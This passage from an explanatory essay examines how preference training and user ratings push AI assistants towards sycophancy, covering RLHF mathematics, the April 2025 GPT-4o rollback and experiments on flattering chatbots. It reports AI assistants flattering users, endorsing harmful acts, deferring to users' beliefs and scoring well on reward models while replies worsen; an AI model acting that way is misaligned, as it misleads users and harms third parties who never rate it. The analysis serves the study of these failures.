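In all of these cases the pressure came from an employer, an insurer, the state or other doctors. Efforts aimed at patients include information booklets and delayed prescriptions, which patients use only if they don't get better. *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* found that delayed prescriptions had mixed effects on satisfaction. Two British studies reported lower satisfaction, one of them clearly, while studies in New Zealand and Spain found no significant drop.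 Delayed prescriptions suit uncertain cases because they keep treatment available without the patient taking the drug at once.

Martinez's team proposed leaving respiratory infections out of doctors' overall ratings. Refusing an antibiotic for such an infection would then no longer lower the rating that other patients use to choose a doctor. The disappointed patient could still see a different doctor the next time he had a cold.

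## How user ratings train an AI assistant, and whose losses they leave out

A telemedicine company can use patients' star ratings to judge its doctors, but an AI developer can use users' ratings to change the assistant itself. A reply that pleases some users today then makes similar replies more likely for everyone later.

In preference training, developers adjust a model towards replies that people rate higher or choose over others. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

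### From two replies to a score

A language model starts by learning to predict the next words in a huge collection of text. At that stage it continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base. From the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model went on to George W. Bush, then to the governor of Florida, and eventually to the rights of plant breeders. Developers next train the model on sample answers, so that it responds in the right form. Then preference training begins:

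1. The model writes two replies to the same question.
2. A person picks the better one. Some developers ask for a verdict on a scale of one to eight, but they usually keep only which reply won.
3. The developer collects many such choices and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a question and a reply into a single number, the reply's score.
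4. The assistant writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring replies more likely.

The winning reply doesn't have to be correct. It only has to beat the other one, and both may be wrong.

The Bradley-Terry formula connects choices to scores. It gives each reply a score r and assumes that the chance of a person picking reply A over reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

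P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%, a two-point lead to 88%, and a five-point lead to more than 99%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change these chances.

The reward model predicts badly at first, so the developer calculates a loss for each pair, −ln P(chosen reply beats rejected reply), and adjusts the model to lower the average loss. The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen reply two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it two points lower. If 88 out of 100 people choose a flattering reply over a candid one, the average loss is lowest when the flattering reply scores about two points higher. That gap would be the same if those 88 people had chosen the reply for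 its accuracy.

In mathematics and programming, developers can often check answers automatically and reward the correct ones, whether or not anyone likes them. They can't do this for advice about a marriage or a business plan. Training on these subjects therefore depends more on people's approval, even though such advice, like other credence goods, is the hardest for them to judge even after they receive it.

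### Training towards the score

The reward model only imitates the people whose choices it learned from, so developers limit how far the assistant can move in pursuit of a high score. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

reward = score − λ × drift

Developers usually measure drift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each reply the trained model writes, they divide the reply's probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model and take the logarithm, then average the results across replies. Drift is zero if training has changed nothing, and large if the assistant now often gives replies it would rarely have given before. The developer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty.

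Under this rule, ideal training makes each reply's new probability proportional to its old probability times e^(score/λ). Suppose that only two replies are possible, that the starting model gives the flattering one 10% of the time, and that this reply scores two points higher. With λ at 1, training raises its share to 45%. With λ at 0.25, the share rises to 99.7%. Training can therefore make nearly every reply flattering even though 12% of raters don't prefer flattery. A heavier penalty limits both harmful and useful changes.

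If training optimizes too hard for a reward model's score, the score keeps rising while the replies get worse. Lambert describes an early experiment at Anthropic, the developer of the assistant Claude. Researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained an assistant to score well on one of the two models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model no longer carried over to the other.

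A second reward model, trained on the other half of the data, can reveal errors that only the first model makes, but not a preference found in both halves. If most raters choose flattering answers, both models will score those answers highly, and a new group of raters would probably choose them too.

### Who rates and who pays

Much of the data comes from hired labellers. According to Lambert, a fairly small contract with a data company costs around $500,000, and a typical contract delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks. The labellers receive detailed written instructions, but Lambert considers it an open question whether they apply those instructions or their own values.

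A labeller who judges a reply to someone else's question has no plan of her own to defend. Lambert asks whether developers should therefore have one person write the question and another choose between the replies, and credits the researcher John Schulman with inspiring this question. In Anthropic's early system, one labeller did both. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis of Anthropic's data by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human evaluators were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. Some of those evaluators may have been the users themselves, rewarding agreement with their own beliefs.

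Users also rate replies, by clicking a thumb up or down or by choosing between two versions. Like the telemedicine patients, they usually do so before they know how the advice turned out. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training chat models for a live product, lists several reasons why thumbs-up make a poor target for training:

- Users often gave no thumb when the assistant asked a clarifying question, then clicked one for the final answer. Training on thumbs therefore favoured long answers over questions.
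- Users tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the signal rewarded flattery.
- The share of positive ratings differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could score well by recognising the use and ignoring the quality of the reply.

After a failed experiment, the developers kept predicted thumbs-up only as one of the scores for ranking sample replies.

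Other AI models now do some of the rating, because they are much cheaper than people. Lambert says nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI ratings in the latest assistants. An AI rater may have learned to favor agreement from its own training, even though it has no plan of its own for the assistant to praise.

Few of these raters pay for the assistant, and some of the people who pay never rate it:

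| Person or firm | Rates replies? | Pays? | Loses if the advice is bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired labeller | Yes, for a wage | No | No |
| Subscriber | Sometimes | Yes | Often |
| Free user | Sometimes | Not in money | Often |
| Employee using a company account | Sometimes | No | Sometimes |
| Employer | Rarely | Yes | Often |
| Advertiser | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Investor who funds free use | No | Yes | Only if the developer suffers |
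| Person affected by a user's decision | No | No | Often |

In most of the older markets, the same person pays for advice and approves it, as a driver does at a garage. (Patients are a partial exception, since an insurer often pays most of the bill.) With an AI assistant, the payer and the person rating the advice may want different things. An employer may be willing to pay for candid advice for its staff, while the staff click thumbs-up for praise. The employer is then in the position of shareholders whose manager hires a consultant to endorse his own project. It can at least compare results across many employees and change suppliers.

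Advertising revenue gives the developer less reason to train for candour, because it depends on users coming back and not on how the advice turns out. Money from investors who fund free use has the same effect, because they are mostly betting on future income.

### The same rating before and after the outcome

Ratings given after users know how things turned out would correct some flattery. In an invented example, one user asks for an opinion on a weak job application, and another asks whether it is all right to move out of a shared flat without notice. In both cases, a flattering reply is worth 8 points to the user at the time, and a candid one is worth 6.

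Flattery later costs the job applicant 3 points, because he sends off the weak application. The tenant loses only 1 point, in embarrassment, but her flatmate loses 6 because he has to cover her rent. If one point of benefit counts as one point of score, the Bradley-Terry formula gives these chances:

| What the rating takes into account | Flattering reply | Candid reply | Chance that the flattering reply wins |
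|---|---|---|---|
| Either user's feelings at the time | 8 | 6 | 88% |
| The applicant's outcome | 5 | 6 | 27% |
| The tenant's outcome | 7 | 6 | 73% |
| The tenant's and flatmate's outcomes | 1 | 6 | 0.7% |

Collecting ratings after the outcome is known reverses the applicant's rating. Under the informed-payer test, he would refuse the flattery because he gains 2 points from it and loses 3. The tenant loses only 1, so she would still want it. Her late rating is honest and well informed, but it trains the assistant to give advice that leaves the two flatmates 5 points worse off than candour would.

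If people chose less consistently, all the percentages would move towards 50%, but the same replies would win.

The developer could subtract a fraction of the flatmate's loss from the flattering reply's score. The tenant's late rating favours flattery by 1 point, so subtracting more than one-sixth of the loss would give the candid reply the higher score. Her immediate rating favours flattery by 2 points, so the fraction would have to exceed one-third. But the developer would need an estimate of the flatmate's loss, which can't be obtained from the tenant's rating.

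Late ratings are also hard to collect. Lambert suggests that developers could learn from what users do, such as asking for a new reply, closing the tab or writing an angry message. Users still do these things long before a job applicant learns that he was rejected. A developer could ask him for a rating a month later, but he may not connect the rejection with the assistant's praise, just as a patient who recovers from a cold may wrongly credit the antibiotic.

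### People who never rate

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) treats training as a problem in social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

Their central assumption is that utilities are linear. Each reply has a set of measurable features, and its value to a person is a weighted sum of them. If the features are warmth and accuracy, one person might give warmth a weight of 3 and accuracy a weight of 1, while another gives warmth 0 and accuracy 4.

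The researchers summarise a trained assistant by its impact, which measures how far its choices shift each feature compared with choosing between replies at random. A person's welfare is then the sum of their weights times the impact:

U_n = θ_n · ψ

Here θ_n is person n's weights and ψ is the impact. Suppose that training raises warmth by 0.5 and lowers accuracy by 0.2. The person who likes warmth gains 1.3 (3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2), while the person who cares only about accuracy loses 0.8 and would have been better off with random choices.

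Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that standard RLHF, modelled without a drift penalty, has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as a lottery, if the training questions are typical of those users later ask. For each question, the lottery picks a labeller at random and gives the reply that labeller would choose. A labeller's weight therefore depends on how often their choices appear in the data.

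The lottery can never pick someone who gives no feedback. It follows, though the researchers don't put it in these terms, that this person's losses get no weight unless the developer adds some. Raters may add a little weight themselves if they care about the people a reply would hurt. Developers can add more through their instructions to labellers or through other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company rewards replies for being correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written rules, as well as for pleasing users. Such rules can cover third parties, but someone at the company has to write them and decide how much they count.

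Even a rating from the injured person may not be enough to prevent harm. If nine people each gain 1 point from a reply and a tenth person loses 20, each of the nine would choose it 73% of the time and the tenth almost never. The lottery would then give the reply about 66% of the time, doing 11 points of net harm each time. Choices show which reply people prefer but only roughly how much they gain or lose, and past a certain point a bigger loss barely changes the count.

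Wojtowicz and colleagues recognise this danger in theory but found that it did not generally arise in their four datasets. One dataset contains people's choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. For this dataset, the researchers calculate the survey respondents' welfare, which reflects how well the decisions match the respondents' views. The patients' own losses count only as far as the respondents cared about them.

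The paper also measures externalities, but of a different kind from the flatmate's unpaid rent. It compares one participant's welfare with and without a second participant in the training data. A user who rewards flattery can, through that data, make the assistant worse for a user who wants accuracy, even if neither ever acts on bad advice. The flatmate, who may not be a participant at all, is harmed by what the tenant does after reading the reply.

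One remedy in the paper is to set a floor under each participant's welfare, then find the assistant with the highest average welfare that keeps everyone at or above their floor. This works like ordinary training with extra weight for the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. The researchers tested it on 2,387 people's comparisons of chatbot replies. Under standard RLHF, some of these people did worse than they would have with random replies. The floors protected them but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it further.

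A developer could in principle set a floor for flatmates too, but they left no ratings, so it would have to find out what they want in some other way. The features would also have to include a reply's effect on a flatmate. If the features describe only the reply's tone, length and accuracy, no choice of weights can account for the flatmate's rent.

The assumption of linear utilities matters less than it might seem, because the features can themselves be complicated. Allowing curved relationships clearly improved predictions of people's choices only in the kidney data, and even there, assuming linear utilities reduced welfare by only about 1%. But if the features omit something people care about, the paper's guarantees hold only approximately.

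Training on user ratings can serve even the raters badly when they disagree with one another. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) argues that RLHF fits a single reward model to everybody's choices and so trains the assistant to please a "mythical user" who may resemble nobody. The paper defines distortion as the best average utility an assistant could achieve divided by the average utility a training method actually achieves. In the worst cases, distortion under RLHF grows exponentially with β, which measures how reliably people choose the reply they value more. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for the mix of replies that holds up best in head-to-head choices against any other mix. Its worst-case distortion is only about half of β, so when β is 10 it guarantees roughly a fifth of the best possible average utility. These worst-case results are a poor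 guide to how a typical assistant performs, and Nash learning, like RLHF, counts only the people who made comparisons.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the change within days because the model had become too flattering. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

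In its later account, OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked helpful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how this can happen even if the main signal stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs ratings score the flattering reply 2 points above the candid one. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs have 20%, the candid reply leads by 0.4 points. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering reply leads by 0.2. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, and if the drift penalty is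 light, the model can change a lot.

OpenAI calls this an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. As in the Gujarat experiment, several things changed at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before launch, but none of those used in launch decisions measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and how much people use the model. These are close to the signals that had helped train the update, so a model that had learned to collect thumbs-up was likely to do well.

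The best warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who weren't the model's customers. They said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they had not been asked to look for sycophancy. Their role was like that of the engineering colleges that retook auditors' readings in Gujarat, but they had no measurements to set against the good test results. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

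The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The complaints came from users. Axios' *AI sycophancy* reports that people described gushing compliments, and that posters on Reddit compared replies that cheered on users who said they had stopped taking their medication. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the model "glazes too much", meaning that it praised people too much.

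Users could rate the model well and still complain about it because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to one reply, while someone who uses ChatGPT all week can notice that it praises everything. That person gets less comfort from the next compliment, like Kőszegi's client who understands her doctor's motives. The people who complained may also have been a minority. Flattery this obvious is the easiest kind for users to reject, and an assistant that agreed only a little too often might have drawn no complaints.

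OpenAI also listed "fueling anger" and "urging impulsive actions" among the model's faults. Both can hurt a user's family or colleagues, who could not rate the responses and often had no way of knowing that ChatGPT was involved.

Besides restoring the old version, OpenAI announced several changes:

- It would treat problems of behaviour and personality as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
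- It was adding tests for sycophancy to its checks before launch.
- It would give more weight to the judgment of expert testers, and might let volunteers try some models early.
- It would change how it collects and uses feedback, to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.
- It would give users more control over ChatGPT's personality.

Both accounts appeared within about a week of the launch, so they record what OpenAI intended, not how well it worked. The plan to weight long-term satisfaction would help the job applicant, whose opinion of the flattering reply falls once he knows the outcome. It would not help the flatmate, because the tenant remains satisfied. Giving users more control over the assistant's personality could make things worse for him if the tenant chooses a more agreeable one. Tests for sycophancy could protect him, since they don't depend on the tenant's approval,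 but only if they include questions like hers and mark a reply down for the harm it would do to someone else.

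## What experiments find about agreeable AI advice

OpenAI's test users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, but other users complained about it within days of its launch. Experiments with agreeable chatbots have had similarly mixed results. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues report that people trusted a flattering chatbot more than a critical one and came away more certain that they were in the right. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that people made smaller errors after talking to a mildly flattering chatbot than after talking to none, and that they slightly disliked a more flattering version.

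### How much the models flatter

Cheng and colleagues collected 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts about quarrels and 6,560 descriptions of harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature. They gave these to 11 AI models and used an AI judge to decide whether each reply endorsed what the user had done. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

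The 49% seems to be a gap in percentage points, not a ratio. People endorsed 39% of the actions in the requests for advice, while the models endorsed about 87%, which is 48 points more. For the Reddit posts, the human rate was zero because the researchers picked posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these posts.

Conlon and Schwardmann measured sycophancy by the reasons a chatbot gave rather than by its verdicts. They listed 201 considerations relevant to the decisions in their experiment and had an AI model note which ones the chatbot raised. About 62% of those it raised supported what the user was already inclined to do. The chatbot was sycophantic by this measure, but it still gave users about three reasons against their inclination for every five in favour.

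### Do users prefer an assistant that agrees?

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, comparing replies that endorsed the user's behaviour with replies that disapproved of it. In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from Reddit and read a single reply. They didn't know that the forum had sided against them. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source 6% to 9% more, and were about 13% more willing to come back with similar questions.

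In the experiments above, each participant saw only one kind of reply, so they rated a single adviser rather than choosing between two. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots in random order. One affirmed the user's views, one laid out several perspectives without taking sides, and one argued back. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming one. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the argumentative one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

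Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were less keen on flattery. For some of each participant's tasks, the researchers also instructed the chatbot to make the user feel confident about their leaning and their reasons for it. Participants rated this version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. About 65% of participants wanted the same chatbot again for a later task. The extra flattery lowered that share by about 1.5 percentage points, though this difference could be due to chance.

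These results fit together if people like some agreement but not too much. In Yu and Rau's *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), about 1,000 people saw replies to workplace and personal conflicts, written at five levels from critical to gushing. People trusted the assistant more when its replies were neutral or mildly supportive than when they were critical, but trust fell as the replies became flattering. Ratings of the assistant's competence followed the same pattern. Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval, the critical end of this scale. Conlon and Schwardmann started with a chatbot that was already agreeable and made it more so, which probably took it past the level people like best.

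Most participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment preferred flattery even though they could have had a neutral chatbot, which fits this pattern less well. One likely reason is that they were discussing their own problems, while Yu and Rau's participants were reading about somebody else's. Flattery is easier to notice when someone else is receiving it. Even in Yu and Rau's study, the most gushing replies regained some perceived warmth when the conflict was about a personal relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues' flattering chatbot may also have been milder than Yu and Rau's upper levels, which praised users lavishly.

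### Does agreement worsen users' own decisions?

Conlon and Schwardmann gave each of 1,510 participants ten of 30 tasks, such as splitting money between savings and shares, estimating a tax bill or deciding how much tedious work to take on for pay. Most of the tasks involved real money. For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to go straight to the decision, talk for about three minutes to a chatbot set up to resemble ChatGPT, or talk to the more flattering version. Every participant experienced all three conditions.

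If flattery pushes people further the way they were already going, those who lean towards a high answer and those who lean towards a low one should end up further apart. Without a chatbot, the two groups' choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely choices vary). After a talk with the ordinary chatbot, people who had leaned high chose 0.113 lower and people who had leaned low chose 0.103 higher:

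change in the gap = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

The gap therefore shrank by about a fifth, although 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen it.

An invented example shows how a chatbot can flatter people and still correct them. Someone who leans towards taking on more work has thought of four reasons for it and one against. The chatbot gives her three reasons for and two against. She already knew the three in favour, but one or both of the reasons against are new to her, so her tally moves from 4–1 to 4–2 or 4–3. If the chatbot had given four reasons for and one against, she might have learned nothing.

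About 77% of the considerations the more flattering version raised supported the user's leaning, and it narrowed the gap by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The extra flattery removed nearly all the correction, though it didn't leave people's choices more extreme than if they had talked to nobody.

The flattering chatbot made participants more confident that their first leaning was right, which the ordinary chatbot didn't do. In tasks that depend on personal preferences, certainty about the final choice rose by 0.19 standard deviations with the flattering version and 0.12 with the ordinary one. A client who judges an adviser by how confident she feels afterwards would pick the flatterer here. Participants evidently judged it on other things too, since they rated the flattering version slightly less useful.

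Seven of the tasks had a correct answer. The ordinary chatbot reduced errors on these tasks by 0.12 standard deviations. The flattering version reduced them by between 0.04 and 0.10, depending on the method of calculation, and the difference between the two versions could be due to chance. The other 23 tasks had no correct answer, so a smaller gap between the groups isn't necessarily an improvement. For example, someone who strongly dislikes risk may be right to keep all her money in savings.

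The size of the narrowing also depends on three yes-or-no tasks. When people are nearly unanimous, any random change of mind brings the two groups closer. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore repeated the analysis using participants' certainty in those tasks instead of their choices. The narrowing fell by about a third, from 0.22 to 0.14, but was still clear.

A more capable model didn't protect users from flattery. Half of the chats used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5.2 corrected people at least as much as GPT-4o did. With flattering instructions, GPT-4o still narrowed the gap by 0.12, about two-thirds of its usual effect, while GPT-5.2 didn't narrow it. Perhaps the newer model was better at following the instruction to flatter.

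Agreeable AI may affect opinions differently from decisions about money. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. But according to Conlon and Schwardmann, in an experiment on four divisive political issues, standard models had no effect, while models instructed to flatter or challenge people sometimes did. Ibrahim and colleagues found that three weeks with a flattering chatbot did not lead people to rate themselves more favourably against the average person.

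### Does it change how users treat other people?

In Cheng and colleagues' live chats about real conflicts, participants who talked to the flattering chatbot felt about 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one. They were also about 10% less willing to make amends, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, where people felt 43% to 62% more in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to make amends. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and about 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical replies, compared with 50% after flattering ones.

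The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may be how they had this effect. A user who describes a quarrel from her own side hears that side repeated. In the informed-payer test, the other person's loss, h_o, deters the user only if she cares about it, and she is less likely to consider a loss that nobody has mentioned.

A warm, chatty reply from the chatbot shifted people's views about as much as a machine-like one. Participants who were told that a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who thought it came from an AI, but both groups were equally swayed. A label saying "written by AI" would therefore not protect the other person in a quarrel.

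Cheng and colleagues measured intentions, and people don't always do what they say they will. The live chats were about past conflicts, and the researchers had asked for ambiguous, fairly minor ones to avoid distressing anyone. People may be harder to sway about a serious betrayal than about an ambiguous slight, but wrongly believing they were right would also do more damage.

Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. At the end, users of the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. The flattering chatbot's users spent as much time with other people as before. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, which seems to explain much of the drop in satisfaction.

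In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single flattering conversation with a chatbot made users expect that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take more effort. They also felt more strongly that they had talked the matter through enough. Both effects were small, but they could keep users from getting the second opinion they most need. A friend who knows both sides of a quarrel can point out what the chatbot left out.

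Ibrahim and colleagues also tested directly for harm to the other person in a conflict. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make users blame the other person more, or see that person's perspective less well, than one with the neutral chatbot. This is evidence that flattery alone does not explain Cheng and colleagues' results, although blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right oneself.

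### Games with other people's money

Eight of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks had a moral side, and in several of them the participant's choice cost or earned other people money. In the dictator game, each participant had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenters doubled whatever the participant sent, but there was a 10% chance that the money would get lost on the way. In the public goods game, three people each decided how much of their $3 to put into a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.2 and split equally.

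Each dollar put in the fund returned 40 cents to the giver and 80 cents to the other two players combined. A player who kept a dollar therefore gained 60 cents and cost the others 80 cents. Understanding this gives a player who cares only about her own money no reason to change her mind. She is like the driver who knows that a lenient emissions test harms his neighbours.

The paper includes two conversations about this game with players who leaned towards giving little. The ordinary chatbot explained to one player that giving nothing would earn that player the most, but it also pointed out what the group would gain. The player gave $1.61. The more flattering chatbot told the other player, who had complained about being let down by people, that it was fine to put their own finances first, and that player gave nothing. Two conversations can't show what usually happens.

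Across the eight moral tasks, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between the two groups by 0.07 standard deviations. The margin of error runs from a narrowing of about 0.21 to a widening of about 0.07. Because the difference in effect between moral and other tasks could be due to chance, Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that the chatbot moderates choices in both. But the moral tasks alone don't show a clear effect.

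The more flattering version's one clear effect in these tasks was to move people who had leaned towards the higher option, usually the more generous or honest one, a further 0.14 standard deviations that way. People who had leaned the other way did not become clearly more selfish. Flattery may therefore have encouraged the generous more than the selfish, at least when strangers and a few dollars were involved. Unlike the other person in a quarrel, a stranger in a game has done nothing to annoy the participant.

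### Why the studies disagree

The main studies asked different questions, as the table shows.

| | Cheng and colleagues, live chats | Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week study | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | 1,364 | 1,510 |
| Main comparison for the flattering chatbot | A disapproving chatbot | A neutral chatbot | No chatbot |
| Topic | A real quarrel from the past | Relationships, careers and habits | 30 set tasks, many about money |
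| Stakes | A relationship, though the answers changed nothing | Everyday life | Usually a few dollars |
| Measure | Feelings and intentions | Feelings and preferences | Choices |

Cheng and colleagues' percentages imply that, on a seven-point scale of feeling in the right, users of the flattering chatbot averaged about 5.2 and users of the critical one about 4.2. The experiment had no comparison group of people who talked to nobody, so we can't tell how much of this difference came from flattery. If such a group would have averaged 5.2, the flattering chatbot changed nothing, and the whole difference came from the critical one making people feel less in the right. If it would have averaged 4.2, the whole difference came from flattery.

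A neutral chatbot doesn't fully solve this problem. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. If the neutral chatbot that Ibrahim and colleagues used also seemed to approve, comparing it with a flattering one would understate the effect of flattery.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment has the opposite limitation. It shows that a mildly flattering chatbot is better than none, but it didn't include a candid one, so it can't show how much better users would have done with frank advice. The informed-payer test compares a flattering report with an honest one, and a chatbot that is better than nothing can still leave its user worse off than an honest one would. The experiment's closest measure of that harm is the difference between its two versions, one of which corrected users by about 0.18 standard deviations less than the other. Across the tasks,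 chatbots that gave fewer supporting reasons corrected people more. If that pattern continued, a chatbot that gave equal numbers of reasons on each side would correct people by roughly another 0.13 standard deviations.

In both studies, people who received more flattery stayed closer to their starting positions. The studies reach different conclusions about whether an ordinary assistant does more good than harm, which probably depends on the task. Most people will readily change a first guess about a tax bill because they have no stake in it. In a quarrel, they have a stake in being right, and the chatbot gets only their side, so it can point out fewer facts they overlooked. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that flattery may do more harm when someone's identity or ego is involved.

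### Can users' choices correct flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann doubt that competition will make assistants more flattering. They sent the opening messages from their tasks to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more reasons for the user's leaning than against it, but about 65% were less one-sided than the chatbot in the experiment. One-sidedness showed no clear upward trend after 2024. Participants also didn't seek out AI advice where it made choices more extreme. They asked for it more in complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less in moral tasks. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leanings than people who used it less.

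This suggests that users may stop developers from adding much more flattery. It doesn't suggest that users will make developers remove the flattery already there, because nobody in the experiment could choose a chatbot more candid than the ordinary one. Extra flattery also lowered the share of people who wanted the same chatbot again by only 1.5 percentage points, while using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o raised it by about 5.6. If the two effects add up, a developer could release a better model that flatters more and still gain users.

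Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce sycophancy, and propose that regulators require tests of models' behaviour before release. Their results show that users would punish an assistant that regularly told them they were wrong. But developers could, for example, build an assistant that acknowledges someone's feelings and still disagrees. Yu and Rau's results suggest that people trust mildly supportive replies more than harsh or gushing ones.

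The choice among three chatbots is closer to what a market offers, and 45% of the participants in that experiment didn't pick the flattering one. Competition could serve both groups, through different assistants or through settings within one. That would help users who want frank advice, but it wouldn't help the people flattered users quarrel with, just as a strict garage doesn't help people who live near a lenient garage's customers.

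Assistants already differ a lot in how much their answers shift with the user's opinion. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) tested 18 models on 349 factual claims, using prompts that hinted at different degrees of belief in each claim but added no new evidence. The score measures how far the model's answer moves when the user's apparent belief moves. To calculate it, they express both as log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the claim is true to the probability that it is false), take the slope of the model's log-odds against the user's, and multiply by 100. A score of zero means the user's opinion makes no difference.

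In August 2026, scores for the leading models in ordinary conversation ranged from about zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, from China's Z.ai. Suppose a model gives a claim a 50% chance of being true when the user seems undecided. If the user then seems 90% sure, a model scoring 28 would move to about 65%, while one scoring zero would stay at 50%.

Competition has evidently not forced every developer to the same level of flattery. But these scores don't show whether a low score wins or loses customers, and agreeing about facts differs from taking the user's side in a quarrel. Yu and Rau tested ten models on real conflicts and also found large differences. They used AI models to rate sycophancy in that part of their study, and the ratings were higher for personal conflicts than for workplace ones.

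Users who want candid advice may have trouble learning from experience which models give it. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot corrected people who listed sycophancy as a drawback of AI no more than it corrected people who didn't, so knowing about the problem didn't noticeably change how they used the advice.

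Testing a model with a few questions can also mislead. Botas and colleagues found that every model deferred more when the user gave it a task that assumed a doubtful claim, even when it clearly mattered whether the claim was true. The leading models' deference scores on such tasks ranged from 17 to 70, and Claude Fable 5's rose from about zero to 19. A buyer might ask an assistant whether her market is growing, get a frank answer, and later receive a business plan that assumes it is growing.

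Published scores could solve part of this problem by letting a user compare assistants on more cases than she could try herself. They should work best where she bears the loss and wants to avoid it. The experiments are consistent with this. People with their own money at stake showed no preference for extra flattery, while a majority of those discussing personal problems preferred it. But the experiments also used different chatbots, so we can't conclude that the difference comes from who bears the loss.

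A better test would offer users the same candid, neutral and flattering assistants for two kinds of decision, one where mistakes harm the user and another where they harm someone else. Users would choose an assistant, see what happened to everyone affected, and choose again. In the existing experiments, people mostly gave their judgments right after the conversation or the decision.

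## How an assistant's agreement harms people outside the conversation, and what protects them

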